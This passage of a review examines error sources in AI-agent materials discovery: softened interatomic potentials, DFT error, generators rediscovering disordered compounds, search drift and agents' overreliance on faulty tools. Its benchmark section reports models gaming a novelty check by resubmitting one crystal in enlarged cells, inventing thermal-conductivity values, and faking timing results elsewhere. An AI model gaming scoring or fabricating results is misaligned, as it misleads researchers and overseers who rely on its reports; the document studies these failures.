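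Much of the error is easy to correct because it is consistent. Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's energies by a single number, fitted to one high-energy configuration of a lithium compound. The slope for that compound rose from 0.86 to 0.97, and the average force error fell by 13%.

OMat24 addresses the cause of softening by including millions of structures with randomly displaced atoms or from high-temperature simulations. Barroso-Luque and colleagues found that models trained only on this collection showed little or no softening. But its DFT settings differ slightly from those of the Materials Project, so developers usually train a model further on relaxation data before entering it in Matbench Discovery. This extra training brought back some of the softening. One model trained this way predicted even softer vibrations than the same design trained on Materials Project data alone. A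 model adjusted for a stability benchmark may therefore be worse at predicting another property.

A potential can also get the sign of the curvature wrong. Negative curvature means that the energy falls when the atoms move in some direction, so the structure isn't a true minimum. *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Liu, Wang and Shen, 2026) compared versions of MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet with DFT along selected directions. When two models predicted positive curvature and the third predicted negative, DFT agreed with the majority in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted negative curvature and the third predicted positive, DFT agreed with the majority in only 5 of 56. When all three predicted negative curvature, DFT agreed in 5 of 14. Multiplying the energies by a positive number can't correct these errors, because it doesn't change the sign of the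 curvature.

These errors can create structures that don't exist. In the compound LiGe₂S, MACE found two separate minima with a barrier between them, but both relaxed to the same structure in DFT. The same happened to nine of ten model minima that Liu and colleagues selected from several compounds. These cases came from a targeted search for disagreements, so the error rates don't apply to crystals in general. An agent could report such a minimum as a new metastable phase, or reject a good crystal because the potential wrongly predicts that it is unstable. A newer potential, SevenNet-Omni, avoided the error in all three compounds on which Liu and colleagues tested it.

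Liu and colleagues checked each suspicious direction with only two DFT calculations, moving the atoms slightly forwards and backwards along it. In 12 new cases where a model predicted negative curvature, they found that nine of the predictions were false.

### Magnetism and disorder

More training data won't help if the calculations leave out the relevant physics. The energy of a magnetic material depends on whether neighbouring atoms' magnetic moments point in the same direction (ferromagnetic) or in opposite directions (antiferromagnetic). Every OMat24 calculation starts from the ferromagnetic arrangement and may never reach a lower-energy one. Barroso-Luque and colleagues compared OMat24 formation energies for 423 compounds with those from the Materials Project. The average difference was 13.5 meV per atom, but most differences above 50 meV involved magnetic compounds, and the largest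 were for compounds that are antiferromagnetic in the Materials Project.

If the candidate is magnetic, using the wrong magnetic state makes its energy too high, and the screen may miss a good material. If a competing phase is magnetic, the same error raises the hull, and the candidate looks more stable than it should.

Small repeating cells also represent disorder poorly. Most OMat24 structures have fewer than 20 atoms in the cell, and the dataset leaves out isolated defects and compounds whose proportions vary. When two elements are scattered randomly over the same set of positions, the free energy, which determines stability above absolute zero, is lower. For an equal mixture of two elements, the reduction is kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 K that is about 60 meV, enough to reverse many stability predictions.

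### Properties with few examples

Stability predictors can learn from millions of DFT energies, but many useful properties have far less data. A leaderboard at NIST, the US standards institute, includes a test of vacancy energies (the energy needed to remove one atom) with only 48 cases. On that test, one potential trained partly on OMat24 has an average error of 0.36 eV. At 1,000 K, an error that large changes the predicted number of vacancies by a factor of about 65.

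Superconductivity has more examples but is harder to predict. On a NIST test set of about 16,400 materials, one model that uses only chemical formulas has an average error of 4.9 K in the critical temperature. That error may be small enough to pick out the best superconductors, but many known ones have critical temperatures below 10 K. A compound predicted to superconduct at 5 K could easily turn out not to superconduct at all.

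Developers try to make up for scarce data by first training models on crystals without property labels. *CLOUD* (Xu, Zhu and Viswanathan, 2025) did this with 6.3 million structures before training on individual properties. For heat capacity, it combined the network with a standard physical formula to predict values at different temperatures. Predictions for unusual crystals remain risky where no such formula exists.

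### Error against DFT and error against experiment

Scores against DFT cover only the first part of a predictor's error against experiment:

prediction − experiment = (prediction − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

For formation energies, DFT's own error is now much larger than the leading machine-learned potential's error in reproducing DFT, which averages about 17 meV per atom. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared DFT with measurements for 1,234 compounds and found an average error of 164 meV per atom for PBE, the approximation behind most training data, and 87 for the newer r²SCAN. The measurements are uncertain too. *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (Reents, Bercx and Pizzi, 2026) estimates their uncertainty at about 25 meV per atom, and possibly above 70 between databases.

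Similar compounds tend to have similar errors in formation energy, which partly cancel in the energy above hull, so an error of 164 meV in the first doesn't mean an equal error in the second. But the remaining error can still give the wrong answer about stability. Huang and colleagues found that uncorrected PBE places iron oxide (Fe₂O₃) 17 meV per atom above the hull and manganese oxide (MnO) 39 meV above it. A strict screen would reject both, though both occur as minerals. r²SCAN correctly places both on the hull.

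Stability predictions for existing materials with unsolved structures are also sensitive to the choice of density functional. *Physics-Guided Crystal Structure Elucidation from Powder X-Ray Diffraction* (2026) describes a search for structures that match measured X-ray patterns. With PBE-level energies, 57 of 96 proposed structures were more than 10 meV per atom above the hull. With r²SCAN-level energies, 14 of those 57 were within 10 meV per atom of the hull.

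A potential trained on more accurate DFT data can be closer to experiment than an existing DFT database. Reents and colleagues took crystals relaxed with PBEsol, a relative of PBE, and recalculated their energies with a potential trained on r²SCAN data. The average error against experiment fell from 178 to 85 meV per atom, without any new DFT calculations. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) reports that another potential trained on r²SCAN data was about as accurate against measured values as r²SCAN calculations. For an agent that can call several potentials, the DFT approximation used to generate a model's training data may matter more than the model's rank on a PBE leaderboard.

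Corrections that are accurate on average can still create false positives. Huang and colleagues trained a network to convert PBE energies to r²SCAN energies, with an average error of 14 meV per atom. It restored six of eight phases whose stability differed between PBE and r²SCAN. However, it also put MoCl₄ on the hull, whereas r²SCAN calculations put it 116 meV above.

### An agent with and without its tools

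In *AGAPI-Agents*, Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025) used both references to separate an agent's errors from errors in its data. They asked the agent's language model, GPT-OSS-20B, for five properties of known materials, once with tools and once without. The table shows how tools changed the average error relative to experimental values.

| Property | Materials tested | Change in average error with tools |
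|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 45 | 27% smaller (7.88 to 5.73 GPa) |
| Dielectric constant | 32 | 46% smaller (2.88 to 1.54) |
| Band gap | 55 | 40% larger |
| Estimated maximum solar-cell efficiency | 28 | 63% larger |
| Superconducting critical temperature | 38 | More than five times as large |

To find out why tools made the agent's answers less accurate for three properties, Lee and colleagues compared those answers with the DFT values in its database. For bulk modulus (21 materials) and band gap (53 materials), the agent reported every database value exactly. The average band gap error of about 0.5 eV therefore came entirely from DFT.

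The error in band gaps depended heavily on the approximation used to calculate them. The average error was 1.42 eV for one common approximation and 0.48 eV for the one the agent normally used. A more computationally demanding method had an average error of 0.27 eV, but on only six materials. Even with the agent's usual method, the average error for oxides was 1.04 eV. A search for an oxide with a 2 eV gap could therefore return mostly unsuitable materials, even if the agent copied the database values accurately.

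For 13 superconductors, the critical temperatures in the database differed from experiment by 3.4 K on average, and the agent's answers differed from the database by 3.6 K. The agent's answers differed from experiment by 5.8 K, less than the sum because some of the errors were in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the agent sometimes replaced a database value with one it had memorized. This can help with a well-known superconductor such as magnesium diboride, for which the database gives 32.7 K but the measured value is about 39 K. A new compound has no measured value to memorize, so a replacement would be a guess.

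Memory probably had the advantage because these materials are well known. In the band-gap test, 50 of 54 formulas had at least 1,000 mentions in the literature. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested 57 crystals with defects and 60 hypothetical compounds. Without tools, the average band-gap errors were 1.86 and 1.25 eV, and the answers clustered around textbook values for the original materials. With tools, the errors were at most 0.003 eV, but the reference values came from ALIGNN, the predictor the agent called. The test therefore shows that memory fails on unfamiliar crystals and that the agent reported ALIGNN's answers faithfully, but it can't show whether those answers were right.

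Tools also made the agent less likely to invent numbers. Lee and colleagues asked about 30 materials that were not in the database, and the agent made up values for eight of them without tools and for one with tools.

### Which predictions to trust

The leading potentials are now accurate enough to screen ordered, non-magnetic crystals of familiar types for DFT calculations. They are especially useful for rejecting crystals far above the hull. They are much less reliable near the cut-off, and Huang and colleagues recommend using more accurate calculations to check decisive cases within several tens of meV per atom of it.

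Agents can now predict vibrations and heat conduction much more accurately if they call a recent model. Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* scores errors in thermal conductivity from 0 (perfect) to 2. One 2026 model scores 0.093, compared with 0.68 for MACE-MP-0 and 1.72 for CHGNet on the main leaderboard. Bulk modulus predictions are also fairly reliable for ordinary crystals, since the DFT values in Lee and colleagues' test were close to experimental values.

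Predicted band gaps are useful for ranking similar materials, but not for claiming a specific value, such as 2 eV for a new oxide, unless the training data came from a more accurate method than standard DFT. An agent needs a separate calculation or an experiment before it reports critical temperatures, defect energies or the stability of magnetic or disordered compounds as findings.

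## Errors from structure generators and from search

A predictor evaluates only the crystals it receives, so an agent can report a false discovery even when the predicted energy and band gap are correct. The crystal might be one that would never form or one that chemists have already described. These errors begin with the program that proposes the crystals, and a search that runs for many rounds can make them worse.

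### How a diffusion generator works

*MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) describes a crystal generator built at Microsoft. The generator represents a crystal by the element at each position, the coordinates of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. During training, a program gradually corrupts known crystals. It scatters the atoms until they fill the cell evenly, pushes the cell towards a cube of average density, and masks the elements. A neural network learns to reverse each small step. The generator proposes a crystal by starting from noise and applying the network repeatedly.

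Users can also steer the generator towards a property. Extra layers, trained on crystals with known values of that property, shift each generation step towards the requested value. Zeni and colleagues had only 5,000 crystals labelled with bulk modulus when they requested 400 GPa, a value typical of superhard materials.

This procedure does not calculate energies. The network learns what stable crystals look like, and its proposals usually resemble them closely. In DFT tests on 1,024 proposals, 95% had atoms within 0.076 ångströms, on average, of their relaxed positions. Zeni and colleagues counted a proposal as stable if it was within 0.1 eV per atom of a hull built from over a million structures. About 75% met this threshold, but only 3% were below the hull. A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* (2025), which accompanies the later journal version, objected that the stricter cut-off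 would reduce the number of materials counted as stable by a factor of 25.

### Valid files, wrong crystals

A proposed crystal can have a sensible cell, balanced charges and no overlapping atoms, and still be unlike anything in nature. One warning sign is the symmetry label P1, which means the crystal has no symmetry apart from the repetition of its cell. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, report that P1 accounts for less than 1% of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the largest collection of experimentally determined inorganic crystals. For some generators, it accounts for nearly half the output.

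The generator can also miss the arrangement that the atoms would adopt. If each sample has a 10% chance of hitting it, ten samples miss it 35% of the time and thirty miss it 4% of the time. More samples help only if the generator can produce the structure at all. MatterGen was trained on cells of up to 20 atoms, so it may never generate the right structure for a compound whose unit cell has 40.

The missing structure can also belong to a competing phase. The calculated hull is then too high, and an unstable candidate can appear stable. Zeni and colleagues compared three search methods on the well-explored vanadium-strontium-oxygen system. MatterGen found five new structures on the combined hull, element substitution found four and random search found two. Substitution alone would therefore have missed at least one stable phase, and random search alone at least three.

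### Known structures with new labels

An agent usually calls a crystal new if a matching program finds no equivalent in a database. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, applied a stricter test. For each generated crystal, they looked for similar crystals in the training data, swapped in its elements, relaxed each result once with a machine-learned potential and checked whether it matched the generated one. They included only chemically plausible crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull.

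| Source of the crystals | Already in the training data | Reachable by substitution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Database crystals held back from training | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

A crystal that substitution could reach may still be a real discovery. Chemists have found many real compounds by substitution, and the last row shows that it could also reach most of the held-back database crystals. But the generators rarely proposed anything that this older and simpler method couldn't. MatterGen produced no cubic crystals in the "neither" column, although its training data covered less than 5% of the possible cubic arrangements.

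Chemeleon2, which was trained specifically to avoid duplicates, produced fewer of them than the other generators, but its share of crystals in the "neither" column was unremarkable. Swapping elements in a known structure was apparently enough to pass the duplicate test.

### Ordered versions of disordered materials

In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions more or less at random. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, found some form of disorder in 47% of ICSD entries. Most generators consider only perfect crystals, according to the review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), so they assign a single element to each position. For a material with shared positions, they therefore produce one specific ordering. A standard matching program then finds no equivalent, because the database entry for the real material lists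 shared positions.

Yamazaki and colleagues checked the output of ten generators trained on the same data and found that between 3.4% and 14.2% of the crystals were ordered versions of disordered phases already in the ICSD. The figure for MatterGen was 6.9%. Screening for stability with DFT doesn't remove most of them. When Yamazaki and colleagues relaxed the P1 examples from two of the generators, roughly 80–90% were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. The energies may be correct for the ordered crystals, but synthesis would probably produce the disordered version.

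### The dispute over TaCr₂O₆

MatterGen's best-known prediction had this problem. For the journal version of their paper, Zeni and colleagues requested crystals with a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, tried to make four compounds, and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆. X-ray diffraction showed the predicted framework, but tantalum and chromium were mixed across positions that the prediction had assigned to one or the other. They call the material novel in their response in the *Peer Review File*.

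Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound reported as new from MatterGen is a disordered oxide with equal parts tantalum and chromium, whose structure crystallographers solved in 1972. The two published structures look different until one is rotated by 90°, after which the oxygen positions agree within measurement error. The 1972 compound was in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data.

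Juelsholt also refitted the published diffraction data. The original fit assumed motionless atoms, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic motion, the refit gave a metal content of 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the old compound's equal parts than to the intended one-third tantalum. Some of the missing chromium was in an impurity that made up 10% of the sample. Juelsholt concedes that the new composition could also be wrong, because Zeni and colleagues did not describe their instrument.

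Juelsholt published the critique without contacting Zeni and colleagues, and their closest thing to a reply came earlier, during peer review. A referee had told them that absence from a database was not enough to establish novelty, so they added 117,700 disordered structures to their reference data and wrote a new matching program to test whether a crystal could be one ordering of a known disordered phase. They still called TaCr₂O₆ novel, possibly because its ratio of tantalum to chromium differs from the old compound's. Juelsholt suspects instead that the software has trouble recognising the same crystal when its unit cell is chosen differently.

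Both sides agree that the sample is disordered. The remaining question is whether a new ratio of two metals in a known series counts as a new material, since chemists could make any number of such mixtures. Juelsholt would count one as new if it had better properties, but this sample's measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, against 181 GPa for the equal-parts compound. Although MatterGen proposed a framework that chemists could make, with a stiffness fairly close to the requested value, an agent that reported a new compound would be reporting a false positive.

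The critique covers one compound and doesn't show that MatterGen mostly rediscovers known materials. Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions and found only some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probably disordered.

### The GNoME list

In 2023, scientists on Google's GNoME project published a list of 384,870 crystals that they considered stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, asked whether the compounds were credible, novel and useful. They found "scant evidence" of any that were all three.

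Ten entries drawn at random each matched a known structure in the ICSD, usually one with higher symmetry. One entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, has hafnium, zirconium and niobium on separate positions. Hafnium and zirconium are almost interchangeable chemically, and niobium would probably mix with them too. If all three share the same positions, the crystal becomes a variant of the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N. Ten entries is a small sample, though. Even if 26% of the list had entirely new structures, a random draw of ten would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

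Some entries aren't credible for other reasons. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and the predicted crystal contains fluorine molecules. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so few of them could have practical uses. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the overall compositions were mostly believable, but they preferred to call the entries "proposed compounds" rather than materials because nobody had demonstrated a function for any of them.

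Two later estimates of disorder in GNoME differ widely because they measure different things. Jakob and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a formula whether a compound will be disordered. It correctly classified 90% of the ICSD compounds held back for testing, and it predicted disorder for 80–84% of the GNoME list. Yamazaki and colleagues looked for known disordered parents and found them for only 0.7% of the 50,000 GNoME crystals they sampled. Their method can find only parents that have already been made and recorded, whereas GNoME's search was designed to explore formulas missing from the databases. So a typical GNoME entry probably doesn't duplicate a recorded compound, but it may well have the wrong arrangement of atoms. Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is uncertain, because GNoME's formulas are unlike most of those the classifier was trained on.

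### Why repeated search is worse than a single screen

In a single screen, the selection effect is limited to errors on crystals already in the pool. An agent that searches in rounds, however, builds each new pool from the crystals it selected in the previous round. Similar crystals tend to have similar errors, so variants of an overrated crystal are usually overrated too, and the next round favours the most overrated of them.

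Suppose x measures how far a candidate is from the training data. Its predicted energy above hull is the true energy plus the predictor's error:

P(x) = T(x) + e(x)

The search moves in whichever direction lowers the predicted value P. The slope of P is T′(x) + e′(x), the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error. Near a truly good material, T′(x) is close to zero, so the slope of the error determines where the search goes next.

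For example, suppose the true energy is 20 + x² meV per atom and the predictor underestimates it by 12 meV for every step away from the training data.

| Steps from the training data | Predicted energy above hull (meV/atom) | True energy above hull (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | −12 | 36 |
| 6 | −16 | 56 |

The search stops at six steps, where the predicted energy is lowest. The predicted energy fell throughout the search, while the true energy nearly tripled. A single screen of candidates within two steps would have chosen one at 24 meV. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is realistic for potentials that underestimate the energies of unfamiliar structures.

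Steering a generator carries a similar risk. In one comparison, Zeni and colleagues trained MatterGen partly on values from a predictor for properties with incomplete data. A generator trained this way also learns the predictor's errors, so they used DFT to count successes.

Repeated search can also correct errors if it receives outside information. In the *MADE* environments, an agent proposes a crystal, receives a formation energy from a reference program and revises its strategy. In the example above, a DFT calculation at six steps would return 56 meV, and a predictor retrained on that result would stop recommending the region. The drift continues when the same predictor guides the search and evaluates the result.

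### Material Discovery Bench

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test run by a company, gave seven language models a long, open-ended search. The target was an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, for use in chips with memory stacked directly on logic. A material had to meet all of these criteria:

- thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K)
- dielectric constant below 10
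- Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) of at least 20 GPa
- shear modulus of at least 6 GPa
- dynamic stability, meaning that no small movement of the atoms lowers the energy

Dynamic stability doesn't guarantee that a crystal is near the hull, because a structure can sit in its own energy minimum well above it.

Every model found materials that passed, and together they found more than 500. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest, averaging 4.0 per run, and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked lowest, averaging 1.3. The models also had to supply a recipe for making each material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists, who reviewed its grading. Only one recipe was plausible. The table shows the verdicts for four of the models.

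| Model | Reviewer would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The grader judged recipes, so a good material with a bad recipe failed, and more than one of the materials may be able to exist. The most common fault was that the recipe had no reasonable route to the intended crystal. This could be because the material is impossible or because the model was weak on thin films. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

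Some models also exploited the scoring. On an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating cells. The novelty check tested only whether the cell was unique, so several copies of a cell joined together counted as a new material. Claude Opus 5 submitted one material 10 times in the same way. On another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although it had been told to use measured values and warned that the grader would recompute them. In one table, the model labelled a conductivity of 660 W/(m·K) "never measured" and listed it between measured values of 684 and 658 for similar films.

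Language models have also exploited tests outside materials science. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) cites an evaluation in which models faked their results by replacing the function that measured time.

A grader that recomputes thermal conductivity detects an invented value only if it differs enough from the real one to change the grade. If an agent lists a film's conductivity as 660 and the real value is 600, the answer still passes, and only a record of tool calls would show that the agent made the number up.

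Recomputing doesn't catch enlarged cells, because a crystal's thermal conductivity, dielectric constant and stiffness don't depend on how many copies of the cell are in the file. If the original passes, all 58 versions should pass. Recomputing also doesn't stop an agent from padding its results with similar materials. Fable 5 noted during one run that each new composition in a family of hydrogen-coated carbon films would add another high-scoring candidate. These films are different materials, but they hardly count as separate discoveries.

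Whether recomputing catches a predictor's error depends on the method. A grader that runs the same potential as the agent will reproduce the error. Discovered Materials verifies candidates with DFT, which checks the potential much better, but an ordered version of a disordered material would still pass.

### Remedies

The simplest fix for the 58 submissions is to reduce every crystal to its smallest repeating cell before comparing them. Negishi and Walsh's substitution test can then separate new structures from new combinations of elements in known structures. An agent should report which it has found, since a new composition in a known structure may still be useful.

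Disordered materials need a different comparison. Yamazaki and colleagues start from an ordered crystal and work out which more symmetrical structures it could have come from. In those structures, positions that held different elements become equivalent, so the elements can share them. A program then searches the ICSD for such a parent structure. In a test on 35 GNoME compounds that a robotic laboratory had reported making, it found disordered parents for 21, including three that an earlier manual analysis had missed. The method also allows the proportions of the elements to change, which matters for compounds like TaCr₂O₆.

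It can't identify a parent that nobody has recorded. Jakob and colleagues' classifier can help there because it needs only a formula. It predicted disorder in nine of the ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri examined. At its stricter setting, it wrongly flags just under 5% of the ordered compounds in the ICSD test set, so it is better suited to choosing which candidates need a disorder calculation than to rejecting candidates outright.

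To guard against drift, developers can score the finalists with a second predictor that the agent can't query. In the worked example, an unbiased second predictor would return 56 meV for the search's favourite, 72 meV above the first prediction. If it had half of the first predictor's bias, it would return 20 meV, and many screens would accept the crystal as metastable. The second predictor should therefore have different training data. Its scores also have to stay hidden from the agent, or the search will begin to exploit its errors too. Developers can still track the gap between the two predictors each round and stop the search when the gap widens.

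A limit on distance from the training data works even without a second predictor. In the example, a limit of two steps would have kept the true energy at 24 meV. However, it may exclude the unfamiliar crystals that made the search worthwhile, so a sensible compromise is to send distant candidates to DFT instead of discarding them. The limit needn't rule out all new structures. Negishi and Walsh found that the low-symmetry crystals in their "neither" group tended to lie in regions with plenty of training examples.

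Changing the generator can also help. In Yamazaki and colleagues' tests, generators that build crystals from symmetry rules produced orderings of known disordered phases less often. The lowest rate was 3.4%, about half of MatterGen's. *Dis-GEN* (2025) was trained on experimental structures from the ICSD and generates crystals with shared or partly empty positions. An agent that uses it still needs a way to estimate the stability of a disordered crystal, because a standard potential evaluates only one definite arrangement of atoms at a time.

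## How agents handle wrong outputs from their tools

Every output of a predictor or generator passes through the agent before the next tool uses it, so the agent could catch a bad value, for example by noticing that a relaxed structure has lost half its atoms. It can also add errors by choosing an unsuitable tool, misreading a unit, passing on the wrong file or ignoring a warning. Much of the best evidence on how agents handle wrong outputs comes from web searches and arithmetic, because researchers can plant an error there and know the right answer.

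### Accepting a plausible wrong value

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models three tools and tampered with the tools' outputs. A web search returned a wrong answer to a factual question. A second language model, which the agent could use to summarise a document, returned a summary containing a false claim. A code executor returned wrong numbers for arithmetic problems.

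The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted error appears in the agent's final answer, among runs where the error reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, counted only on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Agents have to rely on tools for things they don't know, so the override rate is better evidence of misplaced trust.

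| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code executor is the most similar of the three to a property predictor, because it returns only a number. Its errors ranged from 1% to a factor of two, and in half of the problems the sign was also wrong. Models adopted 56% of the errors that kept the sign but only 15% of those that reversed it, so agents do apply some check, though a crude one. They would probably notice a negative band gap, but not a value of 2.0 eV in place of 1.4 eV. When Yang and colleagues raised the errors to between 2 and 101 times, models still adopted 24.5% of them.

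Agents relied on the tools more when they knew less. They adopted 24% of false claims about well-known older papers and 55% of those about papers too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. In arithmetic, they adopted 13% of wrong answers for addition and 57% for logarithms. The rate reached 95% when agents answered questions about long documents using only another model's report.

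A search for new materials resembles that last test, since the agent can't remember anything about a compound that nobody has made. The agent has no grounds for rejecting a predicted value unless it breaks a physical rule or contradicts another calculation. High adoption of wrong values in that situation means that the agent is not working as a check at all, rather than that its judgement is poor.

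Stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also adopted 49–59% of the planted wrong answers on a subset of 90 search questions. Even on questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted the wrong answer 33–40% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also gave six models problems that required one tool to find a fact and another to calculate with it. The models answered over 98% correctly when both tools worked. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 20% for web search with the code executor and 26% for the summarising model with the code executor. In the web-search version, models adopted 63% of the wrong facts and 53% of the wrong calculations. If models adopted the two errors independently, they would avoid both about 17% of the time (0.37 × 0.47), close to the measured 20%. This comparison is rough because some runs never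 received both errors, but it does not suggest that spotting one error made an agent more suspicious of the other tool.

In many runs, the agent seems to have noticed the problem and reported the wrong value anyway. Two Qwen models make their full reasoning readable. They had mentioned some kind of conflict in 88% and 96% of the code-executor runs where they adopted a wrong number, and had written down the correct value in 73% and 64% of them. Across all models, only 4.2% of the search and code-executor answers that contained a planted error included a warning to the user, and a single model, Muse Glimmer, produced about two thirds of those warnings.

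The models' trust in a number also depended on its source. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user's message. The comparison is imperfect because the models had no code executor to call when the user supplied the numbers. Still, it suggests that a model's scepticism towards a person's claims doesn't carry over to its tools' outputs.

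### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared tools that fail openly with tools that fail silently. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, with simulated services. Most trials contained a single fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kind altered a result without reporting an error, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

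Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, silent errors in 58.8%, and sound outputs in 26.8%. The false alarms make the detection of silent errors less useful. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tool outputs in a materials search are silently wrong. At these rates, an agent would question about 29 of the 50 wrong outputs and about 255 of the 950 sound ones. Only about one in ten of the questioned outputs would be wrong, so a researcher would soon learn to ignore the agent's warnings.

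Agents detected the three explicit faults at almost the same rate (91.2–91.6%), even though a timeout needs only a retry and a missing tool needs a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result. A weakness of the measure is that another language model judged detection from the agent's text, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

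In matched pairs from three model families, the version that reasons at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the other version. It changed its next action 10.4 points more often but recovered from faults no more often. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made two sizes of Qwen model less likely to adopt plausible errors with each of the three tools. Both results can be true, because an agent may drop a bad value without remarking on it, but they don't justify a general rule about reasoning models.

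Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated services, which matched that of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time after a silent fault, compared with 63.3% of the time for two fault-free runs. This is little reassurance for materials screening, where an agent mostly reads values and reports them. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads can spoil its report without changing the state of any service.

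### Telling the agent to check

An obvious remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. This had different results in the two studies, probably because they tested quite different things.

| | Yang and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Verify conflicting outputs with further tool calls | Briefly check each result against expectations |
| Models | Six, from four families | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning |
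| Tasks | Single questions, sums and summaries | Multi-step tasks |
| Fault | Present in every relevant output | Occurs once, then the tool works normally |
| Outcome measured | Planted error in the final answer | Agent's text treats the result as a problem |
| Effect on silent errors | Adoption fell from 75% to 70% (search), 39% to 35% (summaries) and 40% to 30% (code) | Detection went from 60.6% to 59.6% |

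Yang and colleagues told the agent what to do when it suspected an error, and the reasoning traces suggest that it often already suspected one. Kraishan instead told the agent to be more suspicious, and measured only whether it expressed suspicion. An instruction could make the final answer more accurate without changing whether the agent expresses suspicion.

The effect of the instruction to verify also varies widely between models. It cut one small GPT model's adoption of wrong code outputs by 29 points but did nothing for Gemma 4. With web search, it helped an open-weight GPT model by 11 points but didn't help the small GPT model. A null result on one pair of Claude models is consistent with this variation. Kraishan's test could also have missed a small benefit. Across all faults, detection rose by 0.6 points without reasoning and 2.5 points with it, but the reported statistics imply margins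 of error of about 4 and 5 points.

Whether a disclaimer helps may also depend on the task. Kraishan cites earlier work in which a short disclaimer did help models detect silent errors, but those models were judging a single output on request. An agent partway through a plan, such as one running a materials search, has other things to attend to.

Asking an agent to verify its tools' outputs takes little effort and is worthwhile, but most of the problem remains. Telling agents to compare each output with their prior knowledge worked better for search and summaries. However, it also made them reject sound information, and accuracy dropped from 94% to 91% when the search results were correct.

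Other remedies did little better. When Yang and colleagues marked search results as having low reliability, adoption fell only from 75% to 70%, even though the prompt told the models to consider the label. This is discouraging for plans to attach an uncertainty estimate to each predicted energy and let the agent weigh it. Further training on examples of resisting false search results lowered adoption by less than five points at best when it did not harm accuracy much, and some training methods raised adoption.

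### Information that goes missing on the way

A correct value can still mislead if information that belongs with it has been lost. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. The agent sends a request to a wrapper, a small program that translates it and passes it to a database's programming interface (API). They counted a call as a silent failure if it appeared to succeed but the information was inadequate for the task and neither the agent nor the user was told of the limitation.

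Researchers confirmed 91 failures across 15 biological databases and similar resources. The API caused 52 of them and the wrapper caused 25. Missing data or fields were the most common fault, followed by faults in searching, filtering and ranking. One API left out the organism that a metabolic model described, although the database's website showed it. One search function couldn't distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form. Misreading by the agent caused only a handful of the failures.

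The count isn't a failure rate, because Singh and colleagues chose databases whose documentation already suggested problems and ran their tests with one small Gemini model. But it does show that some apparent agent errors begin in ordinary software between the agent and its data, since an agent can hardly warn a user about a field that the software never passed on.

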